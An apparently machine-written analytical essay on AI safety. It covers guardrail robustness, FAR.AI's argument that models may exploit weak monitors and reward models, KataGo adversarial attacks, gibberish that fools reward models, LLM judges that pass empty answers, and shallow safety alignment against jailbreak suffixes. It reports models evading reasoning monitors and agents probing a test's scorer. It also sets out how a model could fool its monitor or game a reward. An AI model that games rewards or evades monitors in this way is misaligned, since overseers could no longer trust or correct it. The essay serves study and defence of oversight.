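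### Does a guardrail always have a hole?

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) claims to prove that even a better classifier would have weaknesses. Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. NIST summarises the result as showing that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

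Vassilev's argument adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics. It uses Gregory Chaitin's later version, which concerns the length of computer programs. Vassilev treats a guardrail as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The statement is "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits", where $x$ is a forbidden prompt.

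This statement must be true of some forbidden prompts. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since adding harmless text to one produces a longer one. But there are only finitely many programs of $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt.

Suppose the checker could verify a proof of the statement for some prompt. Then a program could go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof, then output the prompt it is about. Only the number $n$ in this program changes, and it takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down. If the rest of the program takes 5,000 bits and $n$ is a million, the total is about 5,020 bits. The program would output a prompt that, according to the proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify such a proof, even though the statement is true of infinitely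 many prompts.

So far the argument follows Chaitin's. Vassilev then concludes in a single sentence that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow. The checker can't verify a truth about the length of the programs that output a prompt, but a guardrail can block the prompt without knowing that length. For example, a guardrail that refuses everything except a short list of approved questions is finite and lets no forbidden prompt through, though it would be nearly useless. A proof about useful guardrails would need to assume that they let most ordinary language through, which Vassilev's proof doesn't.

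A second theorem is meant to cover real systems, which limit the length of a prompt, but it has a further problem. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so for a large enough $n$, each one is the output of some program of $n$ bits or fewer, and the statement is false for all of them. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem, because a checker can't verify a false statement. But a guardrail isn't weaker for failing to prove a false statement. In principle, a complete list of forbidden prompts would be a perfect guardrail for such a system, though it would be far too long to make.

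Vassilev's informal argument is more convincing. People can phrase a harmful request in an enormous number of ways, and developers can write rules or training examples for only some of them. The Constitutional Classifiers support this argument, since each version blocked more attacks than a chat model alone, but determined people still found ways past most versions. This is good reason to expect any useful classifier to have weaknesses, but it is a judgement from experience and doesn't prove that they exist.

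Even if valid, the proof would not show how hard the weaknesses are to find. Encryption is useful even though every encrypted file has a key that opens it, because finding the key by trial would take too long. Vassilev notes that his proof contains no method attackers could use to construct a prompt. The theorem would apply equally to a guard that fails within ten minutes and one that withstands years of attack, so a developer can't use it to choose between them.

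The red-teaming figures are more useful for that purpose. In the table, people found one high-risk vulnerability per 53,000 queries in the first-generation system and one per 198,000 in the final system. If a company closed every account after 1,000 attack queries, an attacker as skilled as the bounty participants would need about 53 accounts on average against the first-generation system and 198 against the final one. These estimates are rough, especially the second, which depends on a single success. Cryptographers can calculate how many keys an attacker would have to try, but classifier developers can only measure how long known attackers took, and a better search method could make those measurements obsolete.

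Vassilev recommends that developers keep looking for new attacks and update their guardrails as they find them. According to NIST, the aim is to make a new exploit require more resources than attackers have. An update can stop a working prompt from succeeding again, which makes attacks harder for anyone who hoped to reuse it. But the update comes too late to prevent the first successful attack, so Vassilev also advises operators to limit the damage from any single failure and prepare to recover quickly.

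## When the monitored model has reason to fool its monitor

In the tests described so far, the attackers were people or programs that people ran. A monitored model can also benefit from its monitor's mistakes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) argues that this could cause many AI safety plans to fail.

### FAR.AI's argument and its risk table

Most plans for giving an AI system good aims use a "helper" system to train or check it. FAR.AI's best guess was that a moderately well-funded attacker could exploit any current machine learning system that does a difficult task. If the helper has such weaknesses, the main system may exploit them to get a high score or pass a check without behaving well. Its developers would then think their plan had worked.

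The risk depends on the monitored model's ability and incentive to exploit its monitor. Its ability depends on how much computing power it can use to search for a flaw and how much it knows about the monitor. It might have only a rough idea of the likely tests, or it might be able to query the monitor or even read its weights. The incentive is strongest when training rewards the model for whatever the monitor approves. Without such training, a model could still have an incentive if it has long-term aims and knows that other systems are checking it.

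FAR.AI rated five kinds of plan and described the ratings as subjective.

| Plan | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

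Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method that uses a reward model. People compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training makes the main model produce answers that score well. The main model has a strong incentive to fool the reward model because training aims for high scores, whether or not the answers are good.

In scalable oversight, AI systems help people judge work that is too complex to judge unaided. For example, two models might argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. The assistance is meant to stop the main model from tricking people, but it fails when an output fools both the person and the assisting model.

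Imitation learning trains a model to match a fixed set of human demonstrations, so there is no score to inflate. The closest equivalent is memorising the demonstrations, which is fairly harmless. The disadvantage is that the model stops improving at about human level.

Imitative amplification tries to overcome this limit. A model trained by imitation answers a hard question by dividing it among copies of itself, and a new model learns to imitate the combined result. FAR.AI rates the model's ability to exploit its copies as high because a model is well placed to find its own weak points. The incentive is low because the model needs good answers from its copies, so it benefits from avoiding questions that would make them fail. But if one copy fails, its error can spread to every answer that depends on it.

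Auditing tools test or inspect a model without training it. The model may have little information about the test and can't practise on it, and some tools inspect its weights, which it controls only indirectly. It could still have an incentive to pass if it can infer that its developers will use the result to decide whether to release or retrain it.

The table has no row for a monitor that watches a model in use. By the same reasoning, the risk is probably higher for a monitor than for a one-off audit, because a monitor reads text that the model controls directly and may do so thousands of times a day.

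### What happened in Go

The problem may not disappear as AI systems become more capable. FAR.AI's main evidence for this came from the board game Go, which the program KataGo plays far better than any person. Go should favour the defender, because the attacker can make only legal moves and KataGo is built entirely to resist an opponent. KataGo also searches ahead, which gives it a chance to correct a mistaken initial evaluation of a position.

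In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), an adversary trained with less than 14% of KataGo's training compute won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. It won by exploiting a flaw in KataGo rather than by playing Go well. The adversary got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group, and KataGo failed to detect that the ring was about to be captured.

Searching further ahead helped KataGo against some attacks but not against the ring adversary. According to FAR.AI's essay, an earlier adversary won 99% of its games when KataGo did no search but lost when KataGo examined 32 positions per move. The ring adversary still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, although KataGo is already strongly superhuman at 2,048.

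The adversary had a lot of help that a monitored model might not get. It trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network on any position. It won only about 3% of games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs that it had never trained against. But a Go player on the research team learned the strategy and often beat Leela Zero after a few games of trial and error.

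KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The new versions defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries to attack the improved program and tried two defences of their own.

One defence alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary. By the end, KataGo could usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds, but new adversaries still found ways to win. The other defence used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's type of neural network, and the resulting program had the same weakness.

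The table shows how often the new adversaries won against programs with the two kinds of extra training. KataGo becomes superhuman when it searches about 64 positions per move.

| Defended program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
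| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |

The extra training helped. At 4,096 positions per move, the original adversary won 97% of games against an undefended program, while the new ring adversary won 65% against the defended one. But finding new attacks took relatively little compute. The adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds took less than 5% as much compute to train as the defended program, and the one that won 42% took 26%. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, which suggests that it had weaknesses other than rings.

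Most of the new attacks changed the size of the ring or the group inside it. A person who understands the danger can handle all of them fairly easily. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning what makes them dangerous. Tseng and colleagues suspect this is partly because it practises mainly against itself, and a program that never builds such positions has little chance to learn from them.

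If a monitor learns from examples of attacks in the same way, it may recognise those examples but miss close variations. Its task is also harder than KataGo's, because there are far more possible texts than legal moves and no final score to show who won. However, an operator can limit how many attempts a monitored model gets, and these experiments didn't limit their adversaries in that way.

### Whether larger models are harder to fool

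*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), also published by FAR.AI, tested attacks on language models of different sizes. In the simplest kind, the attacker adds a few tokens to an input without changing the right answer, since a spam email with extra tokens is still spam. Larger models were clearly more robust if they had trained on attacks, but size made little difference otherwise.

This is more encouraging than the Go results, but a monitor's developer can't rely on a better base model alone, because the attacker may also improve. If a monitor becomes twice as hard to fool while the monitored model becomes four times as good at finding errors, the monitor is weaker relative to that model than it was before. FAR.AI called for measurements of this kind in 2023, because the danger depends on whether robustness grows more slowly than general ability.

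At the time, FAR.AI put the chance of a solution before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world economy) at 20%, the chance of one afterwards at 45%, and the chance of none at all at 35%. A "solution" meant that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if the system still made many smaller mistakes. These estimates are judgements, but they are why FAR.AI put more hope in plans that tolerate weak overseers than in making overseers robust.

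### Training can find errors without any intent

Training can exploit an overseer's errors even if the model has no bad aims. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, give the calculation for a common training method, group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

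where $R_i$ is its score from the reward model. Suppose seven of eight answers score 15, and the eighth scores 23 because it contains an odd phrase that the reward model overrates. The mean is 16 and the standard deviation is about 2.65, so the eighth answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. Training makes the eighth answer more likely, and so the phrase will probably appear more often in the next batch. Nothing in the calculation distinguishes a good answer from an overrated one.

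To find out how bad such errors can be, the researchers trained a language model to get high scores without requiring its text to be readable. Their main target was the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test. The training used only the reward model's scores, not its weights. The language model produced gibberish, which the researchers compared with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts.

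GPT-5's answers averaged 17.48. Gibberish from one version of the search averaged 33.64, and 97.6% of it outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Gibberish from the other version averaged 43.78, and all 800 responses outscored GPT-5's. Random tokens averaged −3.42 and never outscored GPT-5's answers. The reward model therefore overrates only particular kinds of gibberish, which the search had to find.

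Developers usually train reward models by treating $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$ as the probability that a person would prefer an answer scoring $r_1$ to one scoring $r_2$. Under that interpretation, the gibberish's 16-point lead means that only about one person in ten million would prefer GPT-5's answer.

It does not follow that ordinary training would make a chatbot write gibberish. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, and Zhang and colleagues switched this penalty off. With it, training tries to raise

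$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the earlier version and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is called the KL divergence, so this is known as a KL penalty.

A 20-token string of gibberish might raise the score by 10. If the earlier model gives each token a probability of 0.0001 and the new one gives it 0.5, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is about 17, which outweighs the gain. A 20-token sentence of flattery might also raise the score by 10. If the earlier model gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.2 and the new one again gives 0.5, the penalty is only about 1.8, so training favours the flattery. The KL penalty therefore protects well against gibberish but much less well against a readable answer that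 the reward model overrates.

This makes mistakes about ordinary-looking answers more relevant to most training. Developers also use AI judges in training, with a reward of 1 for an answer the judge marks correct and 0 otherwise. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports that trivial inputs without real reasoning got false passes at rates as high as 80% to 90% from a range of judges, including open models and proprietary ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 4. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that such errors persist even when the judge uses more advanced methods to reach a verdict. Adding examples of the problem to the judge's training data reduced them considerably.

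If a model can solve 30% of the problems it gets, honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.3. If the judge passes empty answers 80% of the time, they earn an average of 0.8, so training would teach the model to stop trying. A developer would notice this quickly by reading a few answers. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of a problem that would take longer to notice, in which weaker judges accept very long but wrong answers. The paper used a stronger judge for this reason, though it does not measure how often weaker ones make this mistake.

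Fooling an overseer can also look like real progress. FAR.AI describes image classifiers that were trained on small adversarial changes and learned to withstand the usual attacks without becoming much safer. They were robust only in a tiny region around each picture, and adversarial pictures made for another model still fooled them.

### Whether human feedback is enough

In a comment on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt trusted fresh human ratings to correct a reward model's errors. Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the essay, doubted that people could supply the ratings fast enough.

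In Greenblatt's view, a reward model only reduces the number of ratings people have to give, so a fragile one reduces it by less. The reward model only needs to be right about the kind of answers the current model gives. But people do need to be able to recognise a bad answer.

Gleave agreed that enough rounds of correction would probably produce an accurate reward model, but he thought this could take an enormous number of ratings. Suppose a reward model overrates 20 features, which can appear in an answer in any combination. Correcting each feature separately takes 20 corrections, but correcting each combination takes more than a million. In the worst case, people might as well rate all the answers themselves instead of using a reward model.

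He also pointed out that adversarial training searches for errors on purpose and still leaves models vulnerable, so it wasn't clear why RLHF, which finds errors by accident, should do better. Greenblatt replied that RLHF doesn't have to do better, because each new set of ratings allows a little more training before the reward model becomes unreliable, and by then people can supply another set.

The later Go experiments give some support to both of them. KataGo learned to beat each adversary it trained against, so repeated correction can fix the errors that adversaries are currently exploiting. But a new adversary could always find more errors. This matters less for a reward model than for a monitor, because developers can stop training once the main model behaves well and then discard the reward model. A monitor stays in use and has to withstand attempts to fool it that come after the last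 correction.

Greenblatt noted that RLHF was already a commercial success and that larger models needed fewer ratings, a trend he expected to continue. Gleave thought this was because RLHF mostly brought out abilities that a model already had. He thought teaching a model to do a task much better than any person would take far more training, and people couldn't supply fresh ratings fast enough. Greenblatt wasn't convinced, because predicting human writing very well may already require a model to be more capable than the people who wrote it.

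Direct Preference Optimization, then a new method, trains the main model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Greenblatt thought it should remove Gleave's worry about ordinary RLHF. Gleave suspected that it would only make the problem less visible, since it derives from the same training objective. Both methods still need ratings, and the use of AI judges in the papers from 2025 and 2026 suggests that developers are willing to replace people with a model when ratings are expensive.

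They disagreed even more about how harmful these errors are. Greenblatt expected them to make a model less useful but not dangerous. In an example from the essay that fits this view, a self-driving car gets a reward of 1 for reaching its destination, −10 for crashing and, because of an error, 3 for circling the block when it sees certain stickers. The car will circle whenever it sees the stickers, which is annoying but hurts nobody. It would be much worse if the error gave the reward of 3 to some kinds of crash instead.

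Gleave worried more that the model would learn to hide behaviour that had once earned a reward. To prevent this, he suggested that developers save a copy of the model, train the original for a while and have people rate its answers. They would then use the ratings to improve the reward model, delete the newly trained model and repeat the training from the saved copy. Only a model that had never exploited a known error would continue to the next stage.

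This would take more compute and more ratings than ordinary RLHF. Gleave thought the difference would be a useful measure of how much weak overseers add to the resources needed for training. The method still depends on people noticing the error, because repetition would not remove a bad answer that everyone rates highly.

In a later discussion, Gleave mostly accepted Greenblatt's account of ordinary RLHF. At worst, he thought, a model might go from exploiting one error to another, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. He was still concerned about tasks too complex for people to judge, because then nobody can supply the correct rating. Greenblatt's argument seems right to me only where people can evaluate the answers, so it gives little reassurance about scalable oversight, which is meant for cases where they can't.

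### Fewer chances after training

A deployed model gets much less feedback about its monitor's errors than a model in training, which receives a score for millions of outputs. The deployed model may never receive the monitor's verdict, and a failed attempt to fool the monitor can alert the people in charge. FAR.AI therefore thinks that a single final check would be hard to fool, even for a model that tried to.

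However, developers rarely run a check only once. They will be reluctant to abandon an expensive model after one failure, so they are likely to adjust its training and test it again. Each repetition is another chance for the model, or the training process, to produce something that passes. A few repetitions may be enough, since the Go player who adapted to Leela Zero needed only a few games.

Using a monitor's verdicts in training has a similar effect, even without any intent to deceive. Suppose a model takes two kinds of harmful action, each 50 times per million actions. The monitor catches 90% of one kind and 10% of the other, so it flags 50 of the 100 harmful actions. If retraining removes only the flagged actions, 5 of the first kind and 45 of the second remain, and the monitor will flag about 9 of them. Flags have fallen by 82% but harmful actions by only 50%, and the monitor's detection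 rate has dropped from 50% to 18%.

FAR.AI recommends keeping the main model and its overseers as separate as possible. The model shouldn't be able to query an overseer that isn't needed for training, and developers shouldn't train on that overseer's results. Developers lose an easy way to correct bad behaviour, but the monitor's verdicts stay meaningful.

Recent reports make it less hypothetical that a model would act against its overseers. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could evade monitors that read its written reasoning, mostly in adversarial evaluations. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that attacked an outside company during a test seemed mainly interested in how the test's scorer worked.

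### How much repeated attempts matter

Suppose a harmful task takes five steps, and the monitor misses 20% of harmful steps on average. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all five is $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%. But the monitor might have a single flaw that makes it miss every step when exploited. If there is a 20% chance that such a flaw exists and that the model's actions happen to exploit it, the chance of missing all five steps is still 20%.

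Both cases have the same average miss rate, so a test that reports only the average can't tell them apart. More generally, if $q$ is the miss rate for a particular kind of task, the chance of five misses in a row is

$$P(\text{five misses}) = \mathbb{E}[q^5]$$

where the average is over the kinds of task. A monitor that misses 90% of steps in a tenth of tasks and about 12% in the rest also has an average miss rate of 20%. It would miss all five steps about 5.9% of the time, almost 200 times as often as in the independent case. A tester can look for this by running several versions of each harmful task and checking whether the misses cluster in a few of them.

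If a flaw lets a model fool its monitor every time, extra checks by the same monitor won't help. A second monitor might, but only if it doesn't share the flaw. FAR.AI favours using several overseers of different kinds for this reason, but warns that weaknesses often transfer between overseers and that a capable model could target several at once.

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of fooling the monitor, an outside user who can retry freely will succeed at least once in 300 attempts about 95% of the time. A monitored model with the same chance per attempt would have to succeed before anyone noticed its failures.

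How much this protects the operator depends on how reliably people respond. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds and $d$ the chance that a failed attempt leads the operator to shut the model down. If the model keeps trying until it succeeds or the operator stops it, its total chance of success is

$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-d)}$$

With $p$ at 1%, this is 1% if every failure leads to a shutdown. If operators can review only a fifth of their alerts, as in the earlier overloaded-monitor example, it rises to 4.8%. If they act on only one failure in a hundred, it is about 50%. The monitor is equally accurate in all three cases, so an operator may gain more from investigating every alert than from slightly improving the monitor.

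## What adversarial strings show about a model's values

If a chat model refuses to help with a crime but helps once a line of gibberish is added after the request, its refusal may have been little more than a habit, since the gibberish gave it no reason to change its answer. But neural networks of all kinds make mistakes on inputs that someone has found by searching for ones that cause mistakes. The model's failure may therefore reveal little about its values, meaning the aims that guide what it does across many situations. Which explanation is right matters to developers because a model with good values could be fairly safe even with a weak monitor.

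### The case for shallow values

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini compares chat models with image classifiers. One classifier was 88% confident that a picture of a tabby cat showed a cat. After a barely visible change to the picture, it was 99% confident that it showed guacamole. Nobody could have seen this weakness from its good results on ordinary pictures. Carlini thinks chat models have the same problem. It's easy to make them look aligned (acting as their developers intend) on natural inputs, but developers want them to be aligned in the worst case too.

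*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence. The researchers tested chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma on 330 harmful requests, and the Llama model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then gave the base models, which have had no safety training, the opening words of a refusal to continue from. With the most effective opening, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Text that starts with an apology usually continues as a refusal, so a base model can look safe without having any values that favour safety.

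Safety training seems to take advantage of this. When the researchers compared each chat model with its base model on harmful answers written in advance, the predictions differed most over the first few tokens. If $h$ is a harmful answer to the request $x$, its probability is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Suppose training lowers the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.6. The harmful answer then has a probability of 0.0006, and the model passes an ordinary test. An attack that raises the first factor to 0.9 brings the probability up to 0.54.

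Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and trace it to the training methods. People who write example answers don't refuse halfway through explaining a crime. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, training rarely penalises what would follow a harmful opening.

Carlini and colleagues noticed in 2023 that a model that begins a harmful answer tends to continue it. In the 2024 tests, the Llama chat model gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when the answer already contained five tokens of harmful text, and 57.0% when it contained 40. The model also gave harmful answers to 54.9% of plain requests when researchers sampled it repeatedly with different randomness settings. Neither test used an optimised string, so unusual inputs can't fully explain the harmful answers.

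Retraining also showed that much of the safety measured in these tests depended on the first few words of the answer. Ordinary training on 100 harmful examples raised the Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When the training method strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 4.6%.

### Training that reaches further into the answer

A shallow refusal might still be easy to deepen. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama model further on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained it to refuse immediately half the time and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve its other behaviour.

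| Test | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Answer starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Repeated sampling, same requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Optimised suffix, same requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The training nearly eliminated failures after a harmful opening but left about 30% to 50% of those caused by suffixes. This suggests that suffixes do more than change the opening words. Ben-Tov and colleagues reached the same conclusion by a different method. They found that suffixes also affect how information reaches the point where the answer begins.

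Later training methods also affect tokens further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average suppression was 2.7 times as large with its method as with standard preference training. In *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, Li and Kim (2025) had the model reassess both the request and its own answer as it wrote, which made it more resistant to several kinds of attack.

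It isn't clear that training a model to refuse in the middle of a harmful answer gives it better values. The model may only have learned a second habit, in addition to refusing at the start. *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety* reports that a few inserted tokens can change a model's later behaviour at any point in an answer, so the weakness at the start is one case of a broader weakness. Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, says in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper safety training is necessary for stronger defences but not sufficient.

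Other evidence suggests that a model can still recognize harm after it has failed to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn at various points in harmful answers, then used a probe to read the model's activations at those tokens. The further the harmful answer had gone, the more clearly the activations distinguished it from a harmless one. The signal was much weaker at the words of the answer itself.

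A model can continue a harmful answer even though its activations contain the information that the answer is harmful. This makes it less likely that the model has failed to learn what harm is. But it doesn't rule out shallow values, since values have to affect what a model does as well as what it can recognise. The weak point may be the connection between recognising harm and stopping, and a developer could try to strengthen that connection without teaching the model a new concept.

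### What an optimised string leaves open

Carlini uses attackers mainly to study the worst case. He argues that if someone trying hard to make a model misbehave can't do it, the model won't misbehave by chance either. But a successful attack doesn't show that the failure is likely to happen by chance, because a search can find failures that chance would almost never produce. There are about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens, as calculated earlier. Even if $10^{24}$ of them overcame a refusal, a random string would do so only about once in $10^{70}$ tries.

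How much a working string reveals about a model's values also depends on how often models with deep values have such strings. Suppose a developer thinks shallow and deep values are equally likely. If 99% of models with shallow values and 95% of models with deep values have a working string, finding one raises the probability of shallow values only from 50% to 51%. Nearly all image classifiers fail on adversarial inputs, which suggests that the real rates may be about this close to each other.

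A test that doesn't require searching for an adversarial string could be much more informative. If repeated sampling drew harmful answers from 80% of models with shallow values and 10% of those with deep values, a model's failure would raise the probability that its values are shallow to 89%. All these percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the sampling results above are better evidence of shallow values than the suffixes.

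With the same invented figures, a thorough search that found nothing would make deep values five times as likely as shallow ones. But such a result is hard to trust because the search may have been too weak. Searches on Vicuna were too weak in 2023, until better methods found suffixes that worked on almost every request.

A contributor to the forum discussion *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* sees almost no connection between adversarial attacks and a model's values. The contributor lists several attacks, including ones on image classifiers and Go programs, and says that none are examples of misalignment, except arguably prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains instructions for it to follow. This seems right about Go, since a program that misjudges a ring of stones is still playing to win. It's less convincing about a chat model, because refusals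 are among the few observable signs of its values.

### People can be misled too

People may also be susceptible to strange inputs, so a model's susceptibility doesn't necessarily prove that it has no real values. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) looked for small changes to pictures that would alter what people saw, by searching for changes that fooled image classifiers trained to resist attacks. The 119 participants saw the altered pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose among nine kinds of animal.

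The largest changes in the main tests had a size of 30, on a scale where two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart. That is like shifting every colour value by about 8% of its range. Random changes of this size don't affect people's answers, but when the changes came from an attack-resistant classifier, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Changes designed to fool an ordinary classifier had almost no effect on people.

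Showing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference. People needed changes about twice as large to be affected as much as the classifiers were. The researchers say they don't know whether such a change exists for every picture, or whether it works on everyone.

The participants weren't necessarily making mistakes, though. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the search as looking for the smallest change that alters what a picture really looks like. If a few well-placed strokes make a dog look like a cat, "cat" may be a reasonable answer. An adversarial suffix is different, because people still see the same harmful request with gibberish after it. The experiment shows that attack-resistant classifiers can label pictures much as people do, but not that people have weaknesses like those of ordinary chat models.

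*Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) reports that adversarial images also affect people. Participants saw two pictures, neither of which showed a cat, and chose the one that looked more like a cat. One had a change that made computer vision programs classify it as a cat. The change biased people's choices by only 2% to 3%, but it was hard to notice even for people looking for it. Sohl-Dickstein worries that AI systems could learn to manipulate people in similar ways.

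Both experiments concern perception. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives an example more relevant to values. Some cult members have given up their possessions, their freedom or even their lives, although people evolved in a world where others often tried to deceive them. A person with good values can join a cult and then do harm as a member. Similarly, a model's failure under attack doesn't prove that it had no values before the attack. But the comparison doesn't show that a model's values are as stable as a person's, because a cult usually takes months to persuade someone, while an adversarial suffix takes only a few tokens.

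### Who supplies the string

FAR.AI considers a weak overseer more dangerous than a weakness in an aligned main model. An aligned model could also have good reason to repair its own weaknesses if it were able to, while a model with bad aims has no such reason to repair its monitor.

The table applies this argument to a monitor that watches a model in use.

| | A string misleads the monitored model | A string misleads the monitor |
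|---|---|---|
| The model has good aims | Someone else must supply the string, and the monitor may still catch the result | Someone else must supply the string, and the model still has no reason to do harm |
| The model has bad aims | The string changes little, since the model may do harm anyway | The model can write the string itself, and may then face no other obstacle |

The two kinds of string therefore differ most when the model has bad aims. If its aims are good, both kinds have to come from outside the model, such as from a malicious user or a web page.

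Let $b$ be the chance that a model has bad aims and $m$ the chance that it gets a harmful action past the monitor. Let $o$ be the chance that an outsider turns a well-meaning model to harm, and $n$ the chance that the monitor then misses the result. The total chance of harm is

$$b\,m + (1-b)\,o\,n$$

With $b$ at 5%, $o$ at 2%, and $m$ and $n$ both at 40%, this comes to 2.8%. Halving the monitor's miss rates would lower it to 1.4%, while halving $o$, the outsider's chance of success, would lower it to 2.4%. If $o$ were 50%, the total would be 21%. Halving the miss rates would then lower it to 10.5%, and halving $o$ would lower it to 11.5%. In this calculation, halving the miss rates always helps more than halving $o$, because the monitor can catch both kinds of harm. The monitor may be harder to improve, though, and the calculation assumes that both miss rates fall by the same proportion.

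Carlini's advice to safety researchers also supports FAR.AI's view. He tells them to avoid problems that can't be solved without solving adversarial examples, because about nine thousand papers have made very limited progress on those. Building a monitor that can stop a hostile and capable model is close to such a problem. A well-meaning model that works only with trusted people and documents may never encounter an adversarial string.

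An overseer's weaknesses can do more lasting damage when it is used in training. A suffix doesn't change a chat model's weights, so the model refuses again once the suffix is removed. But if a model learns to exploit its reward model, training changes its weights, and the new behaviour can appear in every later conversation. FAR.AI therefore gave its highest risk ratings to plans that train a model by rewarding whatever an overseer approves.

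### When outsiders turn a well-meaning model to harm

Carlini and colleagues point out that if advanced models could threaten humanity's survival, a single attack that made one misaligned would be devastating. FAR.AI accepts part of this objection. Discussing a future where AI systems never become robust, it says that good intentions aren't enough if others can trick a model into acting against people's interests. A highly capable model would attract well-resourced attackers such as governments, which may have their own AI systems to help.

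FAR.AI replies that developers can keep outsiders away from a model more easily than they can separate it from its overseers. They could train the model on a network with no outside connection, or let only a short list of people use it. An overseer has to read what the model produces, so isolating the two completely would defeat the purpose of oversight.

This works for a model in a laboratory but much less well for a commercial product. A public chatbot takes text from millions of strangers, and an agent may read thousands of web pages or messages from other AI systems. In Gray Swan's tests, hidden instructions nearly always took control of one open model. An assistant's good values would do little to protect its user if a malicious email could take it over that easily.

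Deterrence might discourage some attackers, but FAR.AI thinks it would be less stable than nuclear deterrence because a country can usually tell who launched a missile but often can't tell who carried out a cyberattack. It also worries that well-meaning models may be needed to restrain misaligned ones, and couldn't do so if they were easy to trick. The argument for putting monitors first therefore applies best to models that few outsiders can access.

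### Whether a monitor's flaws reveal anything about values

A monitor learns to recognise harm from examples, and a chat model learns what its developers consider good in much the same way. If the monitor's concept of harm depends on the kind of fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, the chat model's concept of good may depend on similar patterns. A string that makes the monitor misclassify text would then be evidence about the chat model's values, even if it had no effect on the chat model.

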